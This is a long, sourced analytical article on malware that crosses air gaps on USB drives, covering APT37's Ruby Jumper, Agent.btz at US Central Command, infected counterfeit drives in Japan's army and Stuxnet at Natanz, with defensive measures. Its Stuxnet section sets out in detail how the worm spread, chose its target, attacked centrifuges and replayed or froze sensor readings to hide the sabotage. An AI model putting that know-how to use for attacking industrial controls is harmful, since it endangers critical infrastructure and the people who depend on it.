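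The evidence from Ruby Jumper, a campaign by the North Korean group APT37, consists only of its tools. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. It began with a shortcut file that installed malware while opening an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article. One component of the malware then used USB drives to carry commands in and results out, much as USBStealer had done twenty years earlier. Another hid the files on a drive and replaced them with shortcuts of the same names, so that anyone who tried to open one on another computer would infect it.

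Park names no victim and does not report that the malware reached an isolated computer. The decoy article suggests a target interested in North Korea's view of the world, who could be someone with no isolated network. The samples alone could not have infected a new computer through a USB drive, because one file they needed for this was empty when it arrived. Park thinks the attackers filled it in later, by hand or by sending a command, which would let them decide when the malware started spreading.

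The older record is also incomplete. Kaspersky could not find out how documents collected by USBCulprit reached the attackers, according to Dark Reading's *Kaspersky IDs sophisticated new malware targeted at air gapped systems*. ESET could not find this out for Ramsay, another framework from 2020, according to Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware*. Kruglov and colleagues do write that attackers used the worm they studied to take data from isolated networks, but the public report identifies none of those networks or the stolen documents.

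The group Tropic Trooper had used a tool called USBferry since 2014. The security company Trend Micro reported that it observed the group move from a military hospital towards the military's physically isolated network. An article in 保密观 describes a complete theft. An engineer used a USB drive to copy technical material from an infected internet-connected computer to a classified one, and malware on the drive later brought several classified files out. The engineer lost his job, which suggests that the authorities had traced the leak, though the article doesn't explain how.

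The attacks may have succeeded despite the gaps in these reports. Companies such as ESET discover malware mostly through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none. Researchers would therefore find roughly the same set of tools on the connected side whether or not the attack had worked. The 17 frameworks are good evidence that well-funded groups thought this route worth building for over many years, but weak evidence of how often it succeeded.

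### Where an owner can break the trip

All 17 frameworks in ESET's study needed a working USB port, so doing without USB ports would have stopped them all, but few owners can. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists partial measures that each block a particular step. Keeping email off the connected computers that handle the drives makes the first infection harder. Cleaning each drive before plugging it in can remove the hidden files. Blocking programs from running directly off a drive defeats many of the disguises, but it may not stop an attack through a flaw like the one in Linux, which takes effect before any such rule applies.

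A determined intruder will look for a way to avoid checks on USB drives. Trend Micro reported that Tropic Trooper knew some military organisations checked drives on a separate quarantine computer, and that it targeted less protected organisations connected with them.

保密观 recommends bringing data into classified computers through a one-way import device or an intermediate machine instead of copying it straight from a drive. If the one-way device is the only route, an infected file can still get in, but no data can get out, so the malware's operators never learn the computer's name and the stolen documents stay in their hidden folder. Malware designed to damage something would not need to send data out.

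## Two military networks infected by USB drives

Security companies mostly see the part of an air-gap attack that happens on connected computers and have to infer the rest. But in two cases, armed forces have confirmed that infected USB drives reached their isolated networks. The US military had such an infection in 2008, and Japan's army used infected drives from 2024 to 2025. The malware was simple in both cases, so they show how well the two networks kept out a weak attack.

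### How Agent.btz got in

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The drive carried the worm Agent.btz, which copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then spread through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn (2010), then deputy secretary of defense, gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain* and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

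Soon afterwards, at CFR's public *Foreign Affairs LIVE* talk, Lynn added that the worm reached a classified network when someone used a USB drive to move data there from an unclassified one. Until then, he said, the Pentagon had not believed that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes Agent.btz as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk class in 2007. Such worms relied on Autorun to spread, as Trend Micro's *USBを悪用したサイバー攻撃を解説* (2026) describes. An infected Windows computer copied the worm to every drive connected to it, along with a settings file that made Autorun start the worm on the next computer. People were using drives on both sides of the air gap, which let the worm cross it.

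The military's secret and top secret networks were not strictly air-gapped. Shachtman wrote that they had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. But the worm came in on a USB drive, so the case still shows that removable media can infect a network its owner treats as isolated.

### Outgoing signals and a 14-month clean-up

Once running, Agent.btz tried to download more code from outside the network, according to MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods. On a classified network, these requests could reach almost nothing outside. But each attempt still produced traffic, which was conspicuous because no computer on such a network should be contacting an unknown outside address. This traffic alerted analysts in the National Security Agency's Advanced Networks Operations team, whom We Are The Mighty, a military news site, credits with discovering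 the worm.

The Pentagon's clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months, although fixing a single computer only meant removing the worm and switching off Autorun. Shachtman blamed the delay on the military's inability to cope with even a minor threat. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how staff had configured them, and after more than a month he still had no answer. Lynn put the total at seven million devices on 15,000 networks.

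The drives were probably harder to clean than the computers. A drive can sit in a drawer for months and then infect a computer that technicians have just cleaned. Trend Micro often heard about this problem from customers in those years. The military collected thousands of drives from troops in the field. We Are The Mighty reports that every one of them carried the worm, which sounds like an exaggeration, but new infections did continue well into 2009. Even if technicians found 99% of 2,000 infected drives, the remaining 20 could spread the worm again, infecting 100 computers if each drive were plugged into five.

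The Pentagon therefore banned USB drives and other removable media from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban removed the worm's main way of spreading, but it also hurt units that had been using drives because their network links were weak or missing, according to SecurityLab's *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (2026). After the ban, the military allowed removable media under conditions. It also made security training and software updates mandatory and sped up the rollout of a new system for detecting threats on individual computers. The infection helped bring about US Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010, though Shachtman notes that even before the worm appeared, senior officers were considering the merger that formed it.

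### What remains disputed about 2008

Nobody has publicly traced the first drive. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on it, but he did not explain how the drive reached the base or who plugged it in. SecurityWeek reported that specialists found his story hard to believe, but it described the agency itself as inserting the drive, which Lynn had not claimed. HelixCipher instead writes in *Agent.BTZ* that a soldier used the drive on a public computer and brought the worm back, but gives no evidence for this.

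*US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes at length an October 2026 article in The Register that suggests another route. Justin Henkel, formerly in IT security for the US Air Force, described how pilots planned missions over Afghanistan in the early 2000s. They wrote data to a CD, put it into a classified computer to finish the plan, and carried it to the aircraft. Later they used USB drives instead. Staff bought the drives from shops in Kabul and other cities, sometimes 100 at a time, because that was easier than bringing equipment from the United States. According to Henkel, adversaries noticed and began supplying local sellers with infected drives.

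If Henkel is right, an intelligence agency could have got its malware into a base without knowing which soldier would carry it. But he was describing habits from several years before the infection, and he doesn't claim to know where the 2008 drive came from. His account is stronger evidence that the military was vulnerable to such an attack than that one took place.

It is also unclear whether anyone chose Central Command as a target. Agent.btz copied itself to any drive plugged into an infected computer, so it could have arrived by chance. Officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they could not confirm a foreign spy attack, and one said that months of forensic work had not settled the question. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use such a weak tool, Lynn agreed that it "isn't the most capable threat" but repeated that it was tied to a foreign intelligence service,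 though he would not describe the evidence.

The worm's simplicity is weak evidence that a spy service wasn't behind it. Sednit was using Autorun to attack governments in the same years, and a spy service has little reason to use a zero-day on a network that an old worm can enter. Still, the public case for a deliberate attack depends mostly on Lynn's claim, which people who did the forensic work were reluctant to support.

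The Los Angeles Times reported in 2008 that Russia was suspected and that officials had briefed President George W. Bush, according to a later NDTV report. The Register says a 2016 report from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed the malware to one or more Russian groups. Security researchers have often named Turla, a Russian spying group, partly because some of its later tools resemble Agent.btz. But analyses of the worm were public by then, so other programmers could have borrowed from them. Even if Turla wrote the worm, it may not have aimed it at Central Command.

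The most important open question is whether any secrets left the network. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, which describes what the worm was able to do. In another speech, reported in DVIDS's *Lynn Details Threats to U.S., NATO Cybersecurity*, he said that "our systems were compromised", but he did not say that anyone received a document. One officer told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had gathered and whether any of it got out.

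Information could have left the classified networks on USB drives. Sceptics overlooked this when they argued that an intruder could not have used the worm's back door, or even known that it had reached Central Command, because the networks had so little connection to the internet. According to MITRE, Agent.btz wrote a file to every USB drive connected to an infected computer, with information about the computer and a log of the worm's activity. If someone later used the drive on an internet-connected computer, the file would have crossed the air gap. An intruder who received it would have learned where the worm had spread, but MITRE does not describe the file as containing documents. No public evidence shows that anyone received one.

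### Japan, 2024 to 2025

In February 2025 a soldier at a regional headquarters of the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army, noticed that a computer was running slowly. Staff at the headquarters, in Itami near Osaka, found malware on a USB drive that someone had recently plugged in. The public learned of this only in June 2026, when the newspaper Nikkei published an investigation based on leaked army documents.

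According to CyberInsider, which summarised Nikkei's findings, the headquarters had received eight such drives in March 2024, during relief work after the Noto Peninsula earthquake that January. Investigators found the same malware on six of them. They also examined about 480 computers and found that more than 50 had been connected to an infected drive. Nearly half of those were on isolated networks that handled highly classified information, including data on the command of units. These counts come from the leaked documents. In June the army confirmed only that it had found malware on a drive in February 2025.

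The drives were counterfeits made in China. Each contained a cheap microSD card instead of ordinary memory chips and reported a capacity of 1 terabyte, although it could hold only about 240 gigabytes.

The leaked documents named Ishikawa Prefecture, where the earthquake struck, as the source of the drives. The prefecture replied that it had no record of buying them, according to Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. In September 2026 the army gave a different explanation, reported by 三村 (2026) in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*. Someone serving at the headquarters had brought in the infected drives, although the rules forbade using personal drives for work. The headquarters then registered them as equipment during the earthquake response, and staff used them from April 2024. The person who brought them in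 did not know about the malware, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み* (2026). The army could not find out where the drives came from. Both explanations could be partly true if someone got the drives informally while working in Ishikawa.

### Why scanning missed the drives

The army's rules banned personal drives and required a virus scan when a drive arrived and again when anyone used it. Because the drives never went through normal procurement, they could easily have missed the first scan. Registration then made them look like official equipment, so a colleague who checked the list of registered drives would have found nothing wrong.

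The leaked documents and the army differ on why the later scans failed. According to the documents, the computers' security software had excluded the drives from its scans, and investigators could not determine why. According to the army, staff had not carried out the check that the rules required each time a drive was used. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi had already said in June that the army had not made the required checks, as the Central News Agency's *日自衛隊隨身碟藏中國病毒* (2026) reported.

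Both accounts can be true if staff left the checking to the software. A program that skips a drive raises no alarm, so the user sees the same thing as after a clean scan. A working scan would probably have caught the malware, since an American security company had already documented the strain. Owners can test for this failure by putting a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to detect on a registered drive. If no alarm follows, the scan isn't working.

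### How serious the Japanese infection was

More than 50 computers used the infected drives, but the army found no leak and no sign that the malware had spread to those computers. The Defense Ministry called the malware a "legacy type" that only copied itself and neither stole data nor contacted anyone.

Press reports described a worse incident. A Newsweek story, which BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army*, said that the malware infected a computer as soon as someone inserted the drive, and that a scan found the slow computer infected. But Windows has disabled Autorun for USB drives by default since Windows 7, and Trend Micro writes that old worms that depend on it can no longer start this way. If the army's computers had that setting and the malware worked like those worms, people could have plugged a drive into dozens of machines without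 infecting any. That would explain why the army found no spread, but not the reported infection of the slow computer. The army has not published enough technical detail to settle the matter.

The drives probably weren't aimed at the army. Nikkei found the same malware on counterfeit drives sold on large online shopping sites for 30 to 50% less than genuine brands, and traced them to seller accounts in China. According to Cluley, the malware had also turned up in Japanese factories and research facilities. The American company had linked the strain to a Chinese hacking group, but malware that copies itself can get into a factory or a seller's computer long after its creators have stopped using it. The ministry has not attributed the infection to China.

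After the news broke, the Mie prefectural government checked more than 10,000 of its USB drives and found malware on 47, as 林 (2026) reported in *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*. All of it was old and inactive. At that rate, fewer than one drive in 200 carries malware, so it is practically impossible that six out of eight were infected by separate accidents. The six must have had a common source, either a contaminated batch or a single infected computer that had handled them all. Nikkei found the same malware on drives for sale, which makes a contaminated batch more likely.

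### The government's response

The day after Nikkei's report, the internal affairs ministry sent a confidential notice to all local governments. The ministry told them to scan every file on their USB drives with up-to-date software and to look for drives with less storage than stated, according to *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (Seo, 2026). On 2 July 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced a survey of USB drives in local government (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*).

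The survey was to cover all 1,788 prefectures and municipalities and to ask who made their drives, how many they had and how they used them. A survey the year before had found that only about 10% of local governments strictly enforced their criteria for choosing IT equipment. From July 2027 the ministry plans to limit local governments to buying IT equipment with a low risk of cyber attack. This should keep out new counterfeits but will do little about the drives they already have.

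Under its own September measures, the army will record where each USB drive came from, enforce a malware check at every use, and look for other drives that bypassed procurement. It had known about the problem for 16 months when Nikkei published its report, but had not publicly warned about the counterfeits, which other buyers could still order.

### What sixteen years of rules changed

In the early 2000s Henkel, a 22-year-old of junior rank, warned senior officers that they were breaking the rules by using the same media on classified and unclassified systems, but nobody listened. By 2024 the Japanese army had a rule against nearly everything that went wrong at Itami. In both places, people who needed storage during an emergency used whatever they could get. A ban on personal drives works better if approved ones are easy to obtain, especially during a war or after an earthquake. Even without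 an emergency, people often bring their own. 岡田 (2026) reported in *三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃 全体の3割・3789個が私物だった* that 3,789 (31%) of the 12,357 drives in use at Mie Prefecture were private property.

Microsoft's decision to switch off Autorun may have done more than the rules to limit the spread of malware. Agent.btz spread quickly through American networks, while the Japanese army found no spread after ten months of use. But the malware and the size of the networks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

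Neither infection was discovered by scanning a drive for viruses when it was plugged in. Analysts found Agent.btz because it tried to communicate outside the network, and a soldier found the Japanese malware because a computer was slow. If the Defense Ministry is right that the Japanese malware never tried to communicate, the method that exposed Agent.btz would have missed it. A careful intruder would avoid both kinds of detection by writing malware that used little computing power and left its results on a drive for someone to carry out of the network, as the connected frameworks did.

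## Stuxnet: sabotage of a plant with no line in or out

Malware that only has to damage a machine doesn't need to report back, so crossing the air gap once can be enough. Stuxnet, a worm that most specialists attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Natanz this way between about 2007 and 2010. Natanz was Iran's main uranium enrichment plant and had no internet connection. Analysts have worked out nearly everything the code was built to do, but journalists have published conflicting accounts of who first carried it into the plant.

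### Fragile centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that separates the lighter uranium atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. One centrifuge separates only a little, so at Natanz Iran piped 164 of them together into a cascade of 15 stages. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner traces Iran's model, the IR-1, to a European design from around 1970 that the nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole for Pakistan. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, but it could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

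To keep a cascade running despite the breakages, Iran fitted each centrifuge with three valves that cut it off from the pipes when it began to vibrate. If this happened to several centrifuges in one stage, gas pressure rose in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess. Siemens PLCs controlled this protection system. Centrifuges work close to a vacuum, and even a moderate rise in pressure strains the spinning rotor. Anyone who could reprogram the PLCs could therefore use the protection system to damage the centrifuges.

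### The first version closed valves

In November 2007 someone uploaded the oldest known version, Stuxnet 0.5, to a public virus-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec analyzed it years later. In their paper, *Stuxnet 0.5*, they think the project may have begun by November 2005, when the attackers registered a control server.

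Engineers program a Siemens PLC on a Windows computer, using software called Step 7, and save their work in project files. Stuxnet 0.5 spread through those files. When an engineer opened an infected project, the worm installed itself on the computer. It then infected other projects there and on any USB drive plugged into the computer. It could not infect a computer without Step 7, so it spread only among people who program Siemens controllers. It exploited a weakness in Step 7 but no flaw in Windows. The attackers didn't have to trick anyone into doing something unusual, because engineers exchange project files as part of their job.

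The worm then checked whether it was at Natanz. Engineers label every valve and sensor in a project, and the worm looked for labels that gave the section of the plant, the cascade and the centrifuge's position. It checked for section numbers used at Natanz, up to 18 cascades, and 15 stages, each with a set maximum number of centrifuges, from 2 in the first stage to 24 in the tenth. These maximums add up to 164. The worm scored the cascades on how well they matched and chose the best six. It repeated the check whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the PLC.

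Once on the PLC, the code worked through a fixed sequence:

1. **Wait.** It monitored valves and pressures until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days. One of the conditions was that a single cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or all of them for more than 297 days in total.
2. **Record.** It stored normal sensor readings, 21 seconds of them by Langner's account.
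3. **Attack.** It closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, so that gas kept flowing into the cascade but could not leave. Meanwhile it played the stored readings in a loop to the control room and to the PLC's own program.
4. **Reset.** When the pressure had changed enough, or after about two hours, it opened other valves for a few minutes and went back to waiting.

The exhaust valves should have released the extra gas. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that the code kept them shut by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal. The operators' screens showed the plant running normally throughout, and the alarm software received the same false readings.

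The attackers could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. Instead, the code monitored the centrifuges and ended each attack before that happened. Langner concludes that the aim was to wear out the rotors so that they broke early, often between attacks. Iranian engineers were used to broken centrifuges and would have looked for mechanical causes.

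### The later versions changed rotor speeds

The attackers finished a new version on 22 June 2009. It attacked the PLCs that set the speed of the rotors, rather than the valves. An IR-1 normally spins at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The new code raised this to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, over fifty minutes in all. On the way, the rotors passed through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

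Langner found replayed readings only in the valve attack, although many accounts of Stuxnet describe them as part of the rotor-speed attack. In that attack, the code suspended the PLC's normal program, which also updated the speed readings, so any screen connected to the PLC would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly ever changes in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right.

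This disguise was cruder. An engineer who examined the PLC would sooner or later have noticed that its program stopped for up to an hour. Anyone in the centrifuge hall without ear protection could have heard 164 rotors slow down together.

The new version also spread more aggressively. It no longer depended on project files, and in 2010 the attackers added an exploit for the Windows shortcut flaw that the worm Fanny had used in 2008.

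| | 2007 version | June 2009 version | March and April 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ways to new computers** | Project files, including those on USB drives | Project files, Autorun on USB drives, local networks | Project files, the shortcut flaw on USB drives, local networks |
| **Windows zero-days** | None | One | Four |
| **Equipment attacked** | Gas valves | Rotor drives | Rotor drives |
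| **Readings during the attack** | Recorded values in a loop | Frozen values | Frozen values |

### Why it needed no operator

The attackers had decided in advance what Stuxnet should attack, under what conditions, and how. The code could use labels and sensor readings inside the plant to determine whether it had reached the right target and whether it was the right time to attack, so it did not need confirmation from outside.

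The attackers could still update Stuxnet after releasing it, though slowly. Stuxnet 0.5 could download new code from its control servers, which posed as the website of an advertising agency. It could do little else with them, and McDonald and colleagues think this was because the attackers expected it to end up on isolated networks. Infected computers also passed updates to each other, so if someone carried one updated copy into the plant, every infected computer on its network could receive it.

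The attackers could also learn about results without any signal from the malware. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Natanz and reported how many centrifuges were installed and how many were enriching uranium. These reports presumably gave the attackers a rough measure of their progress, though few sabotage targets are inspected this way.

Working without an operator also made the attack fragile. Langner considers the valve attack so over-engineered that a small mistake, or a small change at the plant, could have stopped it from working. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have disabled the attack.

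The attackers also could not call off the attack. They could stop sending new code, but Stuxnet could not remove the malicious program from an infected PLC. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked connections to the control servers, which ended the attackers' remaining influence. Any PLC still infected could continue its monthly attacks.

### What the attack demanded

Most of the difficulty lay in learning the details of the plant. The attackers needed to know the layout of the cascades, the labels, the types of controller, how the pressure sensors worked, and the range of normal readings. Langner implied that whoever supplied this information knew the plant intimately.

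In Langner's view, code this complex could not have worked without thorough testing on a real cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Criminals and terrorists could not have built such a test plant.

Symantec guessed in its *Stuxnet Dossier* that writing the software took only five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. The 2010 versions used four Windows zero-days, though a security magazine had published details of one in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it. They also carried digital signatures made with certificates from two technology companies, so that Windows would accept parts of the worm as legitimate software. The companies had premises near each other, and Symantec suspected that someone had walked in and stolen the certificates.

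Stuxnet needed none of these zero-days to damage the centrifuges, since on the PLCs it used legitimate features of the Siemens products. The early version used no Windows flaws, apparently because the attackers had someone who could get an infected project file to the right engineer. A well-placed person and a good plan of the plant mattered more to the attack than the zero-days did.

Langner doubts that an attacker would need a government's resources to damage ordinary infrastructure in a similar way. Unlike enrichment plants, power stations and chemical plants use standard designs and equipment from a few suppliers, so an attacker could study one without stealing secret plans. The attacker could also accept a less reliable attack in exchange for a choice of targets.

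### Five suppliers in the worm's own log

Each time a later version of Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to a log that the worm carried. According to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, the company had too few copies of the worm to learn much from these logs when it first published its analysis in September 2010. By February 2011 it had collected 3,280 copies. Their logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all of which led back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

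Symantec did not name the five organizations. Kaspersky spent about two years analyzing some 2,000 files and identified the organizations from the names of their computers and networks, as Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* explains. All five worked in industrial automation or supplied equipment for it. The identifications of Foolad Technic and Kala Electric are less certain than that of Behpajooh, whose network name included the company's full name.

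| Firm | Business | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for heavy industry | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Installing and programming control systems | 28 June 2009, 23 March and 13 May 2010 |
| Neda | Control systems for oil, gas and power | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 19 July 2009 |
| Kala Electric | Developing centrifuges | 11 May 2010 (three computers) |

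The first infection, at Foolad Technic, came only twelve hours after the attackers had finished the code. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) argues that nobody could plausibly have delivered the worm there on a USB drive in that time, and that the attackers probably used another method. Symantec warns that wrong clocks and time zones could distort such intervals, but an error of a few hours wouldn't make hand delivery much easier. At Kala Electric, by contrast, Symantec found that one infected drive had been plugged into three computers.

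Langner reached the same explanation for the choice of firms by studying the code. The attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than Natanz and were allowed inside, rather than attack the plant's defences directly. Sooner or later a contractor would unwittingly bring an infected laptop or drive on site and connect it to the most critical systems, and no guard would object. Langner thinks the security industry had worried for years about malicious insiders while overlooking the much larger number of honest ones with infected equipment.

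An engineer at Neda came close to exposing the operation. Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her book on the attack, that he posted a message on a Siemens user forum on 22 July 2009, two weeks after the infection. He wrote that all his company's computers had the same fault in a Step 7 file. The fault spread when he moved files on a USB drive, but not when he used a CD or DVD. He correctly suspected a virus, but his colleagues' scans found nothing. The thread ended without an answer, and nobody identified Stuxnet for almost another year.

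The published logs trace the worm back to the suppliers, but nobody has shown which firm's employee, if any, carried the 2009 version into Natanz. Together, the choice of firms, the features of the worm and what happened to the centrifuges afterwards make the contractor route by far the most likely explanation for the later versions. The logs start in June 2009, too late to show how the first version got in.

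### Who carried the first copy in?

In September 2019 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Yahoo News reported that Dutch intelligence had supplied the person who carried Stuxnet into the Natanz plant. According to Zetter and Modderkolk's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019), the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence agency, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company, after an earlier front company had failed. He first collected information about the plant that helped the worm's developers target it, and later he brought the worm in. He may have either put it on the plant's systems himself from a USB drive or infected another engineer's system, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant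 Stuxnet*. Germany also contributed technical details of the Siemens controllers, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019).

This story depended on four unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*. It fits the code well. In 2013, Langner had inferred from the new ways of spreading added in 2009 that the attackers might have lost their direct access to people who worked on the plant's systems. In the 2019 account, as described in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, the mole lost his access and the attackers turned to versions that were easier to detect. The sources could have read Langner, though, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

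In January 2024 de Volkskrant published a different account, based on another two years of work and interviews with dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch intelligence services. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the newspaper named the carrier as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. He worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, so he had ordinary reasons to travel there. By this account, he installed water pumps at Natanz in 2007 that carried an early version of Stuxnet. Cyber Daily adds that he became nervous during a family visit to Iran at the end of 2008 and wanted to leave after a day. Two weeks later he died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai, which investigators did not consider suspicious.

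The pump is the weakest part of this story. In SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, Langner objects that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". According to his earlier analysis, the worm runs on Windows computers, and an infected PLC holds only the sabotage code, with nothing that could copy the worm to another machine. So even a pump with its own infected PLC could not have spread it. But a pump supplier might also bring project files or a laptop for setting up the pump, and either could have carried Stuxnet 0.5. Costin Raiu, formerly head of Kaspersky's research team, thought van Sabben could have delivered that version, according to Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes*. The source who mentioned the pump may have confused van Sabben's pretext for being there with how he delivered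 the malware.

The article also put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion, a figure that former CIA director Michael Hayden had reportedly given to one of the newspaper's sources. Raiu and another security researcher, Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure. In *Stuxnet*, security writer Graham Cluley found the estimate hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it. Hayden spoke to the newspaper but could not confirm the story of the pump because the matter was still classified.

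Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* points out that Huib Modderkolk worked on both investigations, and that the second replaced the first's Iranian engineer with a Dutchman. Either sources inside the same intelligence service gave at least one wrong answer, or they described two different people. The Dutch interior minister declined to discuss any Dutch involvement, citing the legal duty of secrecy, in a reply to parliament printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024).

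One piece of evidence predates the discovery of Stuxnet, so later reporting can't have influenced it. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quoted a report in another Dutch newspaper, De Telegraaf, that the AIVD had run a secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry and had recently recalled "one of the agents involved". This makes a Dutch role quite likely. The wording suggests that there were several agents, in which case both the Iranian engineer and van Sabben could have taken part, but the report doesn't identify the one who was recalled.

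It is also unclear whether van Sabben knew what he was carrying. His family thought he had seemed panicked around the time of the attack. If he did know, he knowingly carried the first version of Stuxnet across the air gap, unlike the people who carried the later versions.

### How much damage it did

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, published in December 2010 by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The Jerusalem Post puts the number at around 2,000. Iran has never published a full count, and both estimates depend on what outsiders could observe.

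According to the inspectors' figures in Zetter's account, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 4,592 in August and 3,936 in November. The total drop of 984 equals six cascades of 164 centrifuges each, because Iran had stopped feeding gas to six of the 30 cascades that were running in June. A cascade can go out of service with far fewer than 164 broken machines, and the figures don't show how many centrifuges technicians had replaced in the cascades that kept running. The figures are good evidence of serious trouble at Natanz, but they are not a count of wrecked centrifuges.

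Officials close to the inspectors told the Institute for Science and International Security that up to 10% of IR-1 centrifuges broke in a normal year. At that rate, about 700 of the roughly 7,000 centrifuges installed by June 2009 would have broken in a year without sabotage. Losing 1,000 over a year and a half would be normal, but losing that many in a few months would be far above the usual rate. In January 2010 inspectors noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate, which supports the shorter period. But Langner cautions that nobody outside Iran knows how many PLCs Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

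Estimates of the delay vary even more. DutchNews.nl wrote that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by several years, and Langner estimated two. Yet Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner argued that, with that many spares, even destroying every running centrifuge would not have set Iran back more than two years.

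Stuxnet may well have slowed the plant's expansion, even though output rose from one year to the next. The plant was performing far below its design, and during the second half of 2009 Iran kept installing new centrifuges without feeding them any gas. But a setback of several years is hard to reconcile with the rise in output, and two years looks more like an upper limit than a measured delay.

### How wider spread led to discovery

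Stuxnet 0.5 had sat in a public malware collection since 2007 without attracting attention, because it looked much like an ordinary Siemens project. Langner thinks it might never have been recognised without the later versions, which exploited exotic Windows flaws that any antivirus researcher would notice. Those versions also contained the old valve attack, switched off but still readable, which was the best evidence that the target was Natanz.

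The March 2010 version caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. It started at Behpajooh and on 24 April reached another company's network, most likely that of the Mobarakeh steelworks, which had many computers and business partners around the world. By late September the worm had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The attackers had tried to limit its spread by making each copy on a USB drive delete itself after infecting three computers, but this had little effect because the worm could also spread over local networks.

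In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, was investigating why some computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. It found Stuxnet on one of them and reported the shortcut flaw on 17 June. Microsoft published a warning a month later. The worm's purpose, sabotage, became clear only on 6 August, when Symantec reported that it could hide code on PLCs.

Judging by the logs, Stuxnet's wider spread began at the suppliers. Contractors who carried the worm towards Natanz also took it to their other customers, and it then spread abroad through remote connections between those companies. In a popular account, the worm instead escaped from Natanz through a programming error, when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected PLC and later to the internet. Langner rejects this because an infected PLC could not pass the worm to a laptop.

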